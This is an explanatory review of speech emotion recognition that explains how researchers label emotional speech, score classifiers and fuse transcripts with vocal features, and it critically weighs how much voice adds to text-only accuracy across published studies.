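# Emotion recognition from text and tone of voice: what voice adds to accuracy and how reliable the human labels are

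## The task, the data and the labels

Speech emotion recognition software infers a person's emotion from recorded speech. Some systems use only a transcript, others use only the sound of the voice, and many use both. Every system needs recordings labeled with an emotion, for both training and testing. Those labels usually come from people who listen to a clip and name the emotion they hear, and the listeners often disagree. If adding voice raises a system's score, the system is matching the labels more closely, but it may or may not be better at detecting what speakers feel.

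RAVDESS is a set of recordings by 24 professional actors in Toronto. It uses only two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door." Both are emotionally neutral in wording, and the creators chose them because they match in number of syllables, word frequency and familiarity. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, each actor spoke both sentences in eight tones, including neutral, happy, sad and angry.

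Suppose an actor says a six-word sentence angrily. The microphone signal is stored as a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second. A human transcriber or a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, which keeps the six words but not the angry tone. Software also computes acoustic features from the recording, which are measurements of how the speech sounds, such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and voice quality. *MuSE* (Jaiswal, Bara and colleagues, 2020) used a standard set of 88 such features for each utterance. Newer systems mostly replace these hand-picked measurements with a neural network's encoding of the sound. One common network is WavLM, which was trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech.

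The classifier takes the words, the acoustic features or both, and gives each emotion a score, such as 0.6 for anger and 0.2 for disgust. It predicts the emotion with the highest score. Any method of combining text and voice into one prediction is called fusion. To test whether voice helps, researchers also run a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses only the transcript. The gain from voice is the evaluation score of the text-and-voice classifier minus that of a comparable text-only baseline on the same clips.

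In RAVDESS, each actor recorded 60 clips using only two sentences, and no tone accounts for more than eight of the 60. A classifier that sees only the transcript must give the same answer every time a sentence recurs, so it can label at most eight of an actor's clips correctly. Any system that uses the sound will show a large gain over this text-only baseline, but that gain is weak evidence about ordinary talk, where the words usually carry some of the emotion.

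The last step is to compare the prediction with the label. Sometimes an error is easy to identify, as with a clip in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) that all six human annotators heard as fear and Google's Gemini 3 classified as happy. Most clips are less clear-cut, and judging the prediction depends on what kind of label the clip has and where the label came from.

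### Categories, dimensions and intensity

A category label is a word from a fixed list, which varies between datasets. Annotators of MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, choose from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, plus a free-text "other". MELD's list, used for dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, omits contempt. The list for IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues, has frustration and excitement in place of contempt. Scores on different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

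Instead of assigning emotions to categories, annotators can rate them on scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation, which many papers call arousal, runs from calm to excited. Many datasets add dominance, which runs from weak to strong. Annotators usually rate each scale by choosing from a row of cartoon figures that runs from one extreme to the other, and researchers average the resulting numbers.

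Jaiswal and colleagues used film scenes to provoke emotions in every corner of this space. They chose killings from *Schindler's List* for negative and excited, a death scene from *City of Angels* for negative and calm, two robots dancing in *Wall-E* for positive and calm, and Ben Stiller fighting a dog for positive and excited.

Intensity is how strong an emotion of a given kind is. Irritation and rage are both anger, but rage is more intense. Intensity differs from activation, though the two are easily confused. As the *City of Angels* scene shows, grief at a death can be overwhelming and still belong at the calm end of the activation scale. Intensity also differs from loudness. Someone calling a friend's name across a busy station is very loud but may feel almost nothing.

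Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) point out in *IEMOCAP* that category labels don't record emotional intensity, and suggest using the scales to recover it. This only partly works for anger. Hot anger is more activated than cold anger, but cold anger can be just as intense. Data that vary intensity directly are better for studying it. The RAVDESS actors performed every emotion except neutral at a normal and a strong level. Cao, Cooper and colleagues, in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, used low, medium, high and unspecified levels. These levels only describe what the actors were told to do, though, and listeners may not hear the difference between medium and high.

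### Where the labels come from

The actor's clip of "Kids are talking by the door" can have three different labels. The intended label is the emotion a speaker was asked to express or meant to express. Here it is anger, because the director asked for anger. The perceived label is the emotion outside annotators attribute to the speaker. If three of five strangers who hear the clip choose disgust and two choose anger, the perceived label is disgust. The self-report label is the emotion the speaker reports having felt, which would be boredom if the actor said afterwards that he or she had felt mostly bored. The labels can differ in this way without anyone having made a mistake, and a classifier that outputs "anger" would match only the intended label.

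Intended labels are easy to obtain, because the researcher knows them before the recording starts. The *IEMOCAP* team rejected them because an actor may fail to convey the target emotion and the same performance can strike different people differently. The worry seems justified. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that people who had only the sound recognised the intended emotion in CREMA-D 40.9% of the time. Guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time, so the actors did convey some emotional information, but a classifier that always matched the intended label would disagree with most listeners.

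Most large datasets use perceived labels, which requires merging several annotators' opinions into one. The merged label is usually the plurality label, the category with the most votes. In one IEMOCAP turn, a man whose friend is eager to share news says only "What?" One annotator chose happiness, another surprise, and another excitement. No category received the most votes, so the turn has no plurality label.

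Researchers often leave such clips out. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) uses only the MSP-Podcast clips labelled with one of the eight named emotions, and discards those marked "other" or "mixed" (no clear majority among annotators). This makes the test cleaner and probably easier. The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the full distribution of votes as the target.

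Self-report labels are rare, and they do not all measure the same thing. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) separates momentary reports, which speakers give right after talking, from retrospective reports, which they give after watching their own recordings. IEMOCAP has retrospective reports from six of its actors, who rated the emotional content of their improvised sessions. An actor doing this is judging a performance at least partly from the outside, so the ratings are a poor record of what the actor felt. MuSE has momentary reports, in which speakers rated their own valence and activation after each answer.

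### How researchers score a classifier

For categories, three measures are common.

- Accuracy is the share of clips on which the prediction matches the label. Read it as how often the classifier is right on this particular mix of clips.
- Unweighted average recall starts from recall, the share of a category's clips that the classifier gets right, and averages it over the categories. Read it as how often the classifier would be right if every emotion were equally common.
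- Macro F1 brings in precision as well, which is the share of the clips predicted as, say, anger that really have that label. For each category, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average over categories. Read it as how well the classifier finds each emotion without raising false alarms, with rare emotions counting as much as common ones.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) includes a test set gathered without first filtering for emotional speech, so neutral clips dominate it. Of the 11,668 clips with one of the eight emotion labels, 6,793 are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 58% on these clips. Its unweighted average recall would be 12.5%, because it would get one category entirely right and the other seven entirely wrong, and its macro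 F1 would be about 0.09.

The WavLM baseline that Busso and colleagues trained reaches a macro F1 of 0.206 on this test set, more than twice the trivial program's score. Its micro F1, which equals accuracy when each clip has one label and one prediction, is only 0.280. The trivial program's accuracy is about twice that, assuming both were tested on the same eight-category clips.

Macro F1 scores on natural speech look low to readers used to scores above 90%. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a top tier framework in naturalistic conditions challenge* that a single system with a macro F1 just above 0.4 outperformed more than 95% of the submissions to a 2025 challenge on podcast speech.

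Predictions on a scale need a different measure, since a prediction of 5 for a clip rated 6 is nearly right. The standard one is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. If x stands for the predictions and y for the labels,

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. A value of 1 means that every prediction equals its label, and 0 means that predictions and labels do not vary together at all. Read it as correlation with a penalty for being off in level or spread. Suppose the labels for three clips are 2, 3 and 4 and the predictions are 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. The CCC is 0.25, because every prediction is two points too high.

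CCC also depends on how varied the labels are. The WavLM baseline scores about 0.72 for both valence and activation on the main MSP-Podcast test set and about 0.55 for both on the unfiltered one. The drop is probably partly because the unfiltered speech is mostly neutral, so its ratings cluster near the middle of the scale and leave little variation to predict. A CCC from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the same system's score on another.

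### The main datasets

Six datasets appear often in work on text and voice. The survey *Multimodal Federated Learning* gives the size of CMU-MOSEI and lists its annotations as sentiment, emotion and intensity, but does not describe the annotators.

| Dataset | Speech | Who labelled it | What the labellers had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEMOCAP | Acted: scripts and improvisation by 10 actors, about 12 hours | University students, three per turn for categories and two for scales; six actors also rated themselves | Video with sound, turns in order |
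| MELD | Acted: *Friends*, about 13,000 utterances | Three graduate students | Transcript and video clip |
| MSP-Podcast | Spontaneous: podcasts, 409 hours | At least five crowd workers or trained students per clip | Audio clip |
| CREMA-D | Acted: 12 fixed sentences, 91 actors, 7,442 clips | Intended label from the actor's instructions; perceived labels from 2,443 raters | Sound alone, video alone, or both |
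| MuSE | Spontaneous: monologues by 28 students, about 10 hours | The speakers themselves, and crowd workers | For the workers, single utterances, shuffled or in order |
| CMU-MOSEI | Spontaneous: 23,453 segments from 1,000 YouTube videos | Not described in the survey | Not described in the survey |

IEMOCAP and MELD are the two most commonly used databases for recognizing emotion in conversation from several kinds of input, according to *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026). Both are acted, and Busso and colleagues warn that actors and television shows tend to exaggerate emotion. If they exaggerate it in the voice, results on these two datasets could overstate how much voice adds in everyday speech.

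MSP-Podcast uses clips from podcasts instead of actors. Most podcast speech is neutral, so the team used existing emotion classifiers, some working from sound and some from text, to find clips worth annotating. That is why they added the unfiltered test set. The clips last between 2.75 and 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge and short enough that the emotion probably stays the same. Crowd workers did the first annotations. Around September 2021 the team noticed what looked like bots, with whole batches marked "happy", and switched to student workers, who ended up supplying about two thirds of the annotations. Students whose answers differed too much from their colleagues' had to retrain on clips where they had disagreed. They saw the others' answers after giving their own, so some of the consistency in these labels comes from training.

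MuSE is small, but it has both outside judgements and the speakers' own ratings for the same monologues. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded their students once during final exams and once after, prompting them with questions such as what they felt most grateful for. The crowd workers rated 2,648 short utterances, while the speakers gave one rating for each whole monologue, so comparing the two takes some care. Jaiswal and colleagues do not say in their text whether the workers saw the speakers' faces or only heard their voices.

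A label reflects whatever the annotator could perceive. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) builds on an earlier dataset, EmotionLines, whose annotators had read only the transcripts. In one scene the character Chandler exclaims "This guy fell asleep!" The readers could agree only that the line was not neutral. Annotators who also watched the clip labelled it anger, which Poria and colleagues attribute to an angry, frustrated face and a high-pitched voice.

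Some of the labels in IEMOCAP and MELD must rest on facial expressions that leave no trace in the transcript or the sound. A classifier that uses only text and voice cannot recover these labels, however well it handles the voice. This may affect anger most. The *IEMOCAP* paper cites earlier work in which people perceived sadness better from audio and anger better from video.

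## How a classifier combines words and voice

To use the voice as well as the words, a classifier needs the sound as numbers and a way to combine those numbers with what it gets from the transcript.

### What the voice supplies

The older method is to compute acoustic features with hand-written formulas. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) defines the common features, most of which describe pitch, loudness, timing or voice quality.

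- Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Software records the average level and the movement, meaning whether pitch rises or falls and how widely it varies.
- Loudness depends mostly on the energy of the sound. Its level and its variation are separate features.
- Rate is how quickly the person speaks. Some systems use the length of each vowel instead.
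- Pauses can be summarised as a share of silence. Atmaja and Akagi (2022), in *Two-stage dimensional emotion recognition by fusing predictions of acoustic and text networks*, cut the recording into short frames and compute S = silent frames / all frames, where a frame is silent if its energy falls below a threshold.
- Voice quality covers breathiness, roughness and tension. Jitter is irregularity in the timing of the vocal folds' cycles, and shimmer is irregularity in their strength. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it, and is low in a hoarse voice.

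In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) trained a classifier on the sound alone of CREMA-D's acted clips, located the fractions of a second that most influenced each decision, and measured vocal features there. For correctly classified clips, one of their two methods gave an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness. Fear, happiness and neutral speech all fell between 0.32 and 0.36. Loudness therefore distinguished anger very well but was nearly useless for telling fear from happiness.

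It also worked only for loud anger. Among the clips that the classifier got wrong, angry ones averaged 0.45 sones and sad ones 0.43.

Their pitch figures need more careful interpretation because the average for sadness corresponds to about 29 Hz, far below any normal speaking voice. The software probably counted unvoiced moments as zero, in which case the average reflects both how much of the segment was voiced and how high the voice was.

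Hand-built features usually start from very short frames of audio. Atmaja and Akagi took a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds and computed 23 measurements for each, which turns the longest IEMOCAP clip into 3,409 rows of 23 numbers. They also tried keeping only the mean and standard deviation of each measurement over the whole clip, or 46 numbers. This discards the order of events, so a sentence that starts calmly and ends in a shout gets the same loudness figures as one that starts with the shout and ends calmly.

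A learned speech encoder such as WavLM takes the raw recording, without the formulas, and outputs a list of numbers, called a vector, about 50 times per second. In the large version of WavLM, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The network learned what to put in them by predicting hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. Usually no single number stands for pitch or loudness.

Learned encoders give much better scores. Wang, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *VowelPrompt*, trained simple neural networks on both kinds of input. On IEMOCAP, a network that used the pitch, loudness and duration of each vowel scored 39.6. One that used vectors from HuBERT, a close relative of WavLM, scored 67.6. On MELD, the dialogue from *Friends*, the scores were 44.5 and 56.8. (These appear to be weighted F1 scores, in percent. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each emotion in proportion to how common the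 emotion is, so unlike macro F1 it favours frequent emotions.)

Some of that gap may have nothing to do with tone of voice. Speech encoders also pick up the speaker's words, so a "voice-only" score from a learned encoder partly reflects those words. Li found that models of this type can be good at transcription while often missing the vocal cues that matter for emotion.

### Early fusion

Similarly, a text encoder such as BERT, a network trained on large amounts of written English, turns each word or part of a word into a vector. In early fusion, the system joins the text and voice features, then trains one classifier on them. The simplest version puts one summary vector for the text and one for the voice end to end.

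Casals-Salvador, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *How Attention Shapes Emotion*, joined whole sequences instead. They trained on MSP-Podcast. Their system works as follows:

1. A speech encoder turns the recording into M vectors, and BERT turns the transcript into N vectors of the same size.
2. The system places them in one sequence of M + N vectors.
3. An attention layer updates every vector using all the others, so the vector for a word can absorb information about the sound.
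4. The system compares each updated vector with a learned query vector, which gives each one a weight. The weights sum to 1.
5. It adds up the weighted vectors, and a small classifier turns the sum into scores for eight emotions.

Casals-Salvador and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and trained only the later steps. The choice of speech encoder made little difference. With standard attention, macro F1 on the main test set ranged from 35.0% to 37.3% across four encoders, with WavLM at 36.8%.

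Early fusion lets the classifier learn from combinations of words and voice. For example, "great" in a flat, slow voice can point to an emotion that neither the word nor the voice would suggest alone. But sound produces far more vectors than text, and can outweigh it early in training. *A Simple Method to Enhance Pre-trained Language Models with Speech Tokens* (Calbucura, Guillen and Barriere, 2025) gives typical rates of 50 vectors per second for speech and about 2 for text. At those rates, a 5.5-second clip has about 275 sound vectors and 11 text vectors.

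Calbucura and colleagues dealt with this by converting the sound into discrete codes, keeping fewer than 1% of the code types, chosen for their usefulness on the task, and adding these to the vocabulary of a text language model. This slightly improved emotion recognition on CMU-MOSEI, the YouTube dataset, but a control experiment on another task, classifying faulty arguments in political debates, makes the reason for the improvement less clear. On that task, the text-only model scored 52.3, the model with selected codes 54.8, and a model with randomly selected codes 53.9, so randomly selected codes produced more than half of the gain.

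### Late fusion

In late fusion, one classifier reads the text, another processes the voice, and the system combines their predictions. The usual formula is a weighted average. For each emotion e,

p(e) = w × p_text(e) + (1 − w) × p_voice(e)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the text counts.

Suppose someone says "Fine, do what you want" in a tense voice. The text classifier leans towards neutral and the voice classifier towards anger. With w = 0.6, the combination looks like this:

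| Emotion | Text classifier | Voice classifier | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34 |
| Anger | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| Sadness | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24 |

The system predicts anger. If w were 0.8, neutral would score 0.42 and anger 0.36, so the system would predict neutral. For the same speech, the prediction switches from anger to neutral when w rises above about 0.71.

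Researchers usually choose w by trying several values on labelled clips and keeping the one that scores best. The best weight therefore depends on how annotators labelled the clips, and it will probably give voice more influence if they heard the recordings than if they read only transcripts.

A single weight is also crude, because voice is better for some judgements than for others. Atmaja and Akagi trained separate text and voice networks to predict valence, activation and dominance. Voice was better for activation, while text was better for valence on IEMOCAP but not on their other dataset, a selection of improvised and natural conversation from MSP-IMPROV. They replaced the weighted average with a support vector machine, a standard method for learning from a modest number of examples. For each scale, it takes the two networks' predictions and outputs a final one. It can rely more on the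 text network for valence and more on the voice network for activation, and the combination performed better than either network alone.

Late fusion is easy to build and inspect, and each classifier can be trained on different data. But the combining step receives only the classifiers' predictions, such as "neutral 0.50" and "anger 0.60", so most of the detail is lost, including which word the speaker stressed. In a weighted average, a given voice prediction also contributes the same amount to the result whatever the words were.

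### Gated and attention-based fusion

A gate lets the weight vary from clip to clip. If h_text and h_voice are the two summary vectors, a typical gate computes

g = σ(W[h_text; h_voice] + b)

h = g × h_text + (1 − g) × h_voice

The square brackets mean the vectors are placed end to end. W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The formula resembles the one for late fusion, but this system mixes features before making a prediction and calculates g separately for each clip. A noisy recording might get a g of 0.9, while a clear one with bland words might get 0.3. Training can produce this pattern in the gate only if the pattern makes predictions agree better with the labels.

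*LPGNet* (2025) computes separate weights for text and voice and adds the weighted features. *MSF-SER* (2025) uses the gate described above to merge two kinds of text feature, then uses the merged text to scale and shift each acoustic feature. Voice is therefore the main source, and text corrects it. This design suits predicting positions on emotion scales better than tasks where the words alone are usually enough to identify the emotion.

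Cross-attention works at a finer level than one weight per clip. In *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), each text vector acts as a query and the system compares it with every sound vector. The standard formula, which Li sets out, is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the queries, made here from the text. K and V hold the keys and values, both made from the sound, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each text vector matches each moment of sound. Softmax turns the scores for each text vector into weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the sound. The vector for "fine" could draw mainly on the moment when the speaker's pitch jumped, or on a sigh two seconds later. Then the roles reverse, and each sound vector queries the updated text. The system in *Emotion as a Distribution* does this twice.

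Attention takes a lot of computation for long recordings, and Casals-Salvador and colleagues tested five replacements that need less. Standard attention kept the best average score on both test sets. It took 0.55 milliseconds for a 10-second input and 48.59 milliseconds for a 400-second one, so the time a replacement saves matters little for clips of a few seconds.

### Writing the voice into a prompt

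All of these methods feed numbers to the classifier. A language model that accepts only text can instead take a written description of the acoustic features.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Beyond Silent Letters*. They measured five features of each utterance: average volume, volume variation, average pitch, pitch variation and speaking rate. They sorted each value into levels such as "low" or "very high", where possible relative to the same speaker's usual range, and added a phrase describing these levels to the prompt. In one example, they described the single word "yeah" as having low volume, very low pitch and a very low speaking rate. The prompt also included the preceding conversation and a list of emotions to choose from.

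Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with and without descriptions of the speaker's voice. On IEMOCAP, the descriptions raised weighted F1 from 70.1 to 72.0, and to 72.6 when they also covered the voice in recent turns. On MELD, the score fell from 67.4 to 67.1. A second version, which replaced the plain descriptions with interpretations, such as that loud speech might indicate excitement, scored 67.6 on MELD. These MELD differences are about the size of the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues blame the sound quality of MELD, which is taken from *Friends* and has background laughter, overlapping speakers and very short lines. That fits the results, though IEMOCAP and MELD differ in many other ways.

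VowelPrompt, which Wang and colleagues at Meta and Arizona State University published in February 2026, describes individual vowels instead of whole utterances. One description of a sentence can hide a sharp rise on a single word, and vowels carry much of the pitch and energy in speech. The method has four steps:

1. Software aligns the transcript with the recording to find where each vowel starts and ends.
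2. For each vowel it measures pitch level, pitch slope, pitch variation, loudness, loudness variation and duration.
3. It adjusts the values for the speaker and for the type of vowel, since some vowels are naturally longer than others, and sorts them into five levels.
4. It writes the levels out as sentences and adds them to the transcript.

In one IEMOCAP example, a speaker tells a partner, "You've got to be more positive about things." Annotators labeled the line as frustration, though the words could be simple encouragement. Besides the words, the prompt includes details such as the high and steeply rising pitch of the vowel in "got."

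Wang and colleagues report that adding voice information to a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B raised weighted F1 from 70.32 to 73.46 on IEMOCAP and from 67.44 to 69.61 on MELD. The MELD gain would be more interesting, because the 2024 descriptions had not helped there. But the text-only baselines are questionable. Wang and colleagues list both under the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, yet they match, to two decimals, scores that Wu and colleagues had published for the base LLaMA-3-8B (70.32) and LLaMA-2-7B (67.44). If Wang and colleagues reused those scores, some of the apparent gain from voice could come from a different model or training setup.

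There is better evidence that the model uses the descriptions. On MELD, a version with additional reinforcement learning scored 68.90 with the correct descriptions. When Wang and colleagues gave each utterance another utterance's descriptions, the score fell to 41.72. They also swapped descriptions between happy and sad clips in IEMOCAP. The model labeled happy clips "sad" 18.7% of the time with their own descriptions and 45.8% of the time with descriptions from sad clips.

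These tests show that the descriptions influence the answer, but not how much correct descriptions help. A score of 41.72 is far below what the transcript alone achieves, so the test mostly measures how much false descriptions lower the score of a model trained to rely on them. Measuring the gain from voice requires a comparison with a model trained without descriptions, which is where the baseline problem arises.

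### Consulting the voice only when the text leaves doubt

The systems described so far use the voice for every clip. *EmoRouter* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the text and adds the voice only if the text leaves more than one plausible emotion. If doubt remains, it adds video. It uses existing language models that accept text, sound and images, without further training. One reason for adding inputs only when needed is processing time. With one of these models on MELD, an average utterance took 0.21 seconds with text alone, 0.38 with text and voice, and 4.12 with video as well.

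EmoRouter uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, to decide what counts as doubt. It first runs the model on labelled clips and scores each clip as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the labelled emotion, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 clips and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the method takes the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new clip contains every emotion with a probability of at least 0.3. EmoRouter stops and returns the most probable emotion if the set has one emotion or none, and moves on if it has more.

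Normally, a set built this way contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided the new clips resemble the old labelled ones. This guarantee doesn't hold for EmoRouter because it uses the same labelled clips to pick the error rates, so the size of the set serves only as a rule for when to stop.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, from IEMOCAP, a speaker says the other person would probably prefer someone who "didn't take everything so hard". From the text alone, the model scores frustrated at 0.525 and sad at 0.464. With the illustrative threshold of 0.3, both emotions are in the set, so EmoRouter adds the recording. Sad then rises to 0.969 and frustrated drops to 0.029, which leaves only sad in the set, matching the label.

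The recording was the only new input, so it caused the shift. Yu and colleagues credit the speaker's slow, downcast delivery, which is plausible, but the model could have produced the same probabilities by reacting to something else in the sound. A probability of 0.969 also doesn't mean that the answer has a 97% chance of being right. In another IEMOCAP clip, someone says "I guess this is why I came." From the text alone, the model assigns neutral a probability of 0.820. With the voice added, it assigns sad 0.998, but the label is happy. It assigned a higher probability to this wrong answer than to the right answer for the earlier clip. It switched to happy only with the video, which shows the speaker smiling.

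Yu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the label does not establish which cue reflects the true emotion. The three annotators may also have disagreed. If two chose sad and one chose frustrated for the first line, the label would be sad, but the text-only split would be closer to their votes than 0.969 is.

Overall, the later stages corrected more predictions than they made wrong. With one of the models on IEMOCAP, continuing past an earlier stage corrected the prediction for 10.5% of test utterances and made a correct one wrong for 5.8%. On MELD, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. Both results include the effect of video, so they do not measure the effect of voice alone.

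Starting with the text also has a built-in weakness, because words can point clearly to the wrong emotion. For the *Friends* line "Oh, my baby!", the text alone gave joy a score of 0.995, so EmoRouter stopped there without using the voice, although the label was sadness. Adding the voice would not have helped much, as joy still scored 0.948. But a sarcastic compliment could be misread in the same way, and its tone may be the main clue to the emotion.

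## How much accuracy voice adds to text

Adding voice to text usually raises the score of a classifier trained to recognize emotion by zero to seven points. Ready-made audio models sometimes do worse with the recording than with the transcript alone. One 2026 paper reports a gain of 12 points, but its comparison isn't rigorous enough to trust.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of what voice adds compares two classifiers that differ only in whether they receive audio. Both label the same clips, use the same text model and transcripts from the same stated source, and have about the same capacity (roughly, the number of values that training can adjust). Researchers train each classifier several times and report the average and spread of its scores. Few published comparisons do all of this, and omitting one step can change the result as much as adding voice does.

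A comparison of text with voice can unintentionally leave out clips from one side. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on lines from MELD, a dataset of dialogue from *Friends*, first with transcripts alone and then with the recordings as well. With a short prompt, its accuracy was 59.7% from text and 58.0% from text and voice. But the second figure excludes the 5.5% of lines for which the model gave no usable label when it had the recording. Counting those lines as errors would lower that figure to about 54.8% and increase the loss from adding voice from 1.7 points to almost 5.

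The choice of text model also affects the measured gain from voice. Jing and Laban used one model for both conditions, whereas many studies give the transcripts to a separate text-only model. When Jing and Laban gave the transcripts to gpt-5.2 instead, accuracy on them shifted by up to 1.5 points, which is enough to hide or double a small gain.

Comparing models of different sizes can even reverse a result. In *ABHINAYA*, Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on podcast speech. Among their models with 7 billion parameters, the one that used both speech and text had a macro F1 of 35.43 and the speech-only one had 33.87 (F1 scores in this section are in percent), so adding the words helped by about 1.6 points. But their best speech-only model had 13 billion parameters and scored 37.68, and comparing the speech-text model with that one would suggest that the words hurt.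 The 1.6-point gain may also be too high, because Dutta and colleagues picked the training loss (the formula that penalises errors) that suited the speech-text model best. With the loss that their speech-only models used, the speech-text model scored 34.73, about 0.9 points above the speech-only model of the same size.

Repeated runs matter because a neural network starts training from random values, so two runs of the same system give different scores. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* lists ten-run averages on MELD for nine rival systems, with standard deviations in F1 of 0.5 to 1.6 points. If two classifiers each have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8, so a gain of two points could easily be luck. Averaging ten runs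 of each classifier reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6.

The accuracy of the transcripts can matter most. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained a small speech-and-language model with human transcripts and again with the output of Whisper, a speech recogniser. On MELD, Whisper's word error rate was 32%, so its wrong, missing and extra words came to about a third of the number of words in the human transcript. Speech alone gave a macro F1 of 32.1. Adding Whisper's text raised this by 5.7 points, and adding the human text raised it by 13.9. On IEMOCAP, where the word error rate was only 8%, Whisper's text added 4.8 points and the human text added 6.3.

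The transcript source affects the gain from voice as well as the gains from text. Transcription errors don't affect a speech encoder, so voice should look more useful when the transcript is bad than when it is perfect.

Comparing a score from human transcripts with one from automatic transcripts can make voice appear to reduce accuracy. Watawana and colleagues tested Gemma 3, a text model, on MELD, and it scored 47.3 with human transcripts. One version of their own text-and-voice system scored 48.6 with human transcripts and 37.1 with Whisper's. Compared with Gemma's score, the first result makes voice appear to add 1.3 points, and the second makes it appear to lower accuracy by about 10. Neither comparison is fair, because Gemma is about nine times larger and wasn't trained on MELD.

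### Text alone against text and voice

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how the score changes. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*, report ablations for both MELD and IEMOCAP. Their text-only system uses a sentence encoder they trained on emotion-labeled tweets, Reddit comments and other text. For the voice, they ran each recording through a speaker recognition engine, software that identifies who is talking. A small network trained on acted emotional speech reduced the output to 128 numbers, and the system attached the same 128 numbers to every word in the line.

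On MELD, accuracy rose from 58.1% with text alone to 62.5% with text and voice. On IEMOCAP, with four emotions, it rose from 66.2% to 72.9%. Adding the speaker's face to text and voice raised accuracy to 64.8% on MELD and 74.3% on IEMOCAP.

The text encoder and the final network were the same with and without voice. On MELD, adding voice gave about 87 more correct answers on 1,966 test clips, which is probably too many to be explained by the choice of clips. But Wang and Beigi ran no significance tests and do not report repeated runs, so it is unknown how much of the gain is due to random variation in training.

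The engine that produces the 128 numbers was designed to identify speakers, and the same few characters do most of the talking in *Friends*. The voice data may therefore have helped partly by identifying the speaker, which would help if some characters are angry or cheerful more often than others. Wang and Beigi acknowledge that a fixed vector cannot capture changes in the voice during a line.

A text classifier can get the speaker's identity without audio. EmoBERTa reads the current line, the surrounding lines and the speakers' names, and *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* lists its accuracy on MELD as 64.1%. This is higher than Wang and Beigi's score with text and voice. The two scores come from different sets of clips, because Wang and Beigi discarded about a quarter of MELD, but voice might well have added less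 to a stronger text baseline. Giving their text-only system the speaker's name would be an easy way to test this.

The 12-point gain comes from *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Yeste and Rivas-Arévalo, 2026), which used another set of labelled *Friends* dialogue, from the SemEval 2024 competition. The best text model was 50.68% accurate and the best voice model 35.43%. Combining the outputs of the two models (late fusion) raised accuracy to 62.97%.

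The large gain from combining two such weak models is hard to explain. The text model was wrong on 49.3% of clips. If the voice model did equally well on easy and hard lines, it would be right on about 35% of those, or 17.5% of all clips. To gain 12.3 points, the combined model would have to get roughly 70% of these clips right without losing any that the text model already had right. The two models may have made errors on unusually different clips, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. Yeste and Rivas-Arévalo do not explain how they combined the predictions. They had a training set and a test set but no third set for tuning the combination, and they report no repeated runs. They describe the work, which grew out of an undergraduate project, as a reference point and ask readers not to treat it as definitive.

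Gains are much smaller on Hume-Vidmimic2, a set of video clips rated from 0 to 1 for six emotions, including amusement and empathic pain. *Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026) reports an average correlation between predictions and ratings of 0.465 for text alone and 0.356 for voice alone. Text, voice and face together reach 0.479, so voice and face add 0.014 to text. The paper also lists results for other systems, in which adding a HuBERT speech encoder raised the correlation from 0.401 to 0.413 with one text encoder and from 0.376 to 0.397 with another. With the first text encoder, voice added nothing for admiration and about 0.03 for excitement.

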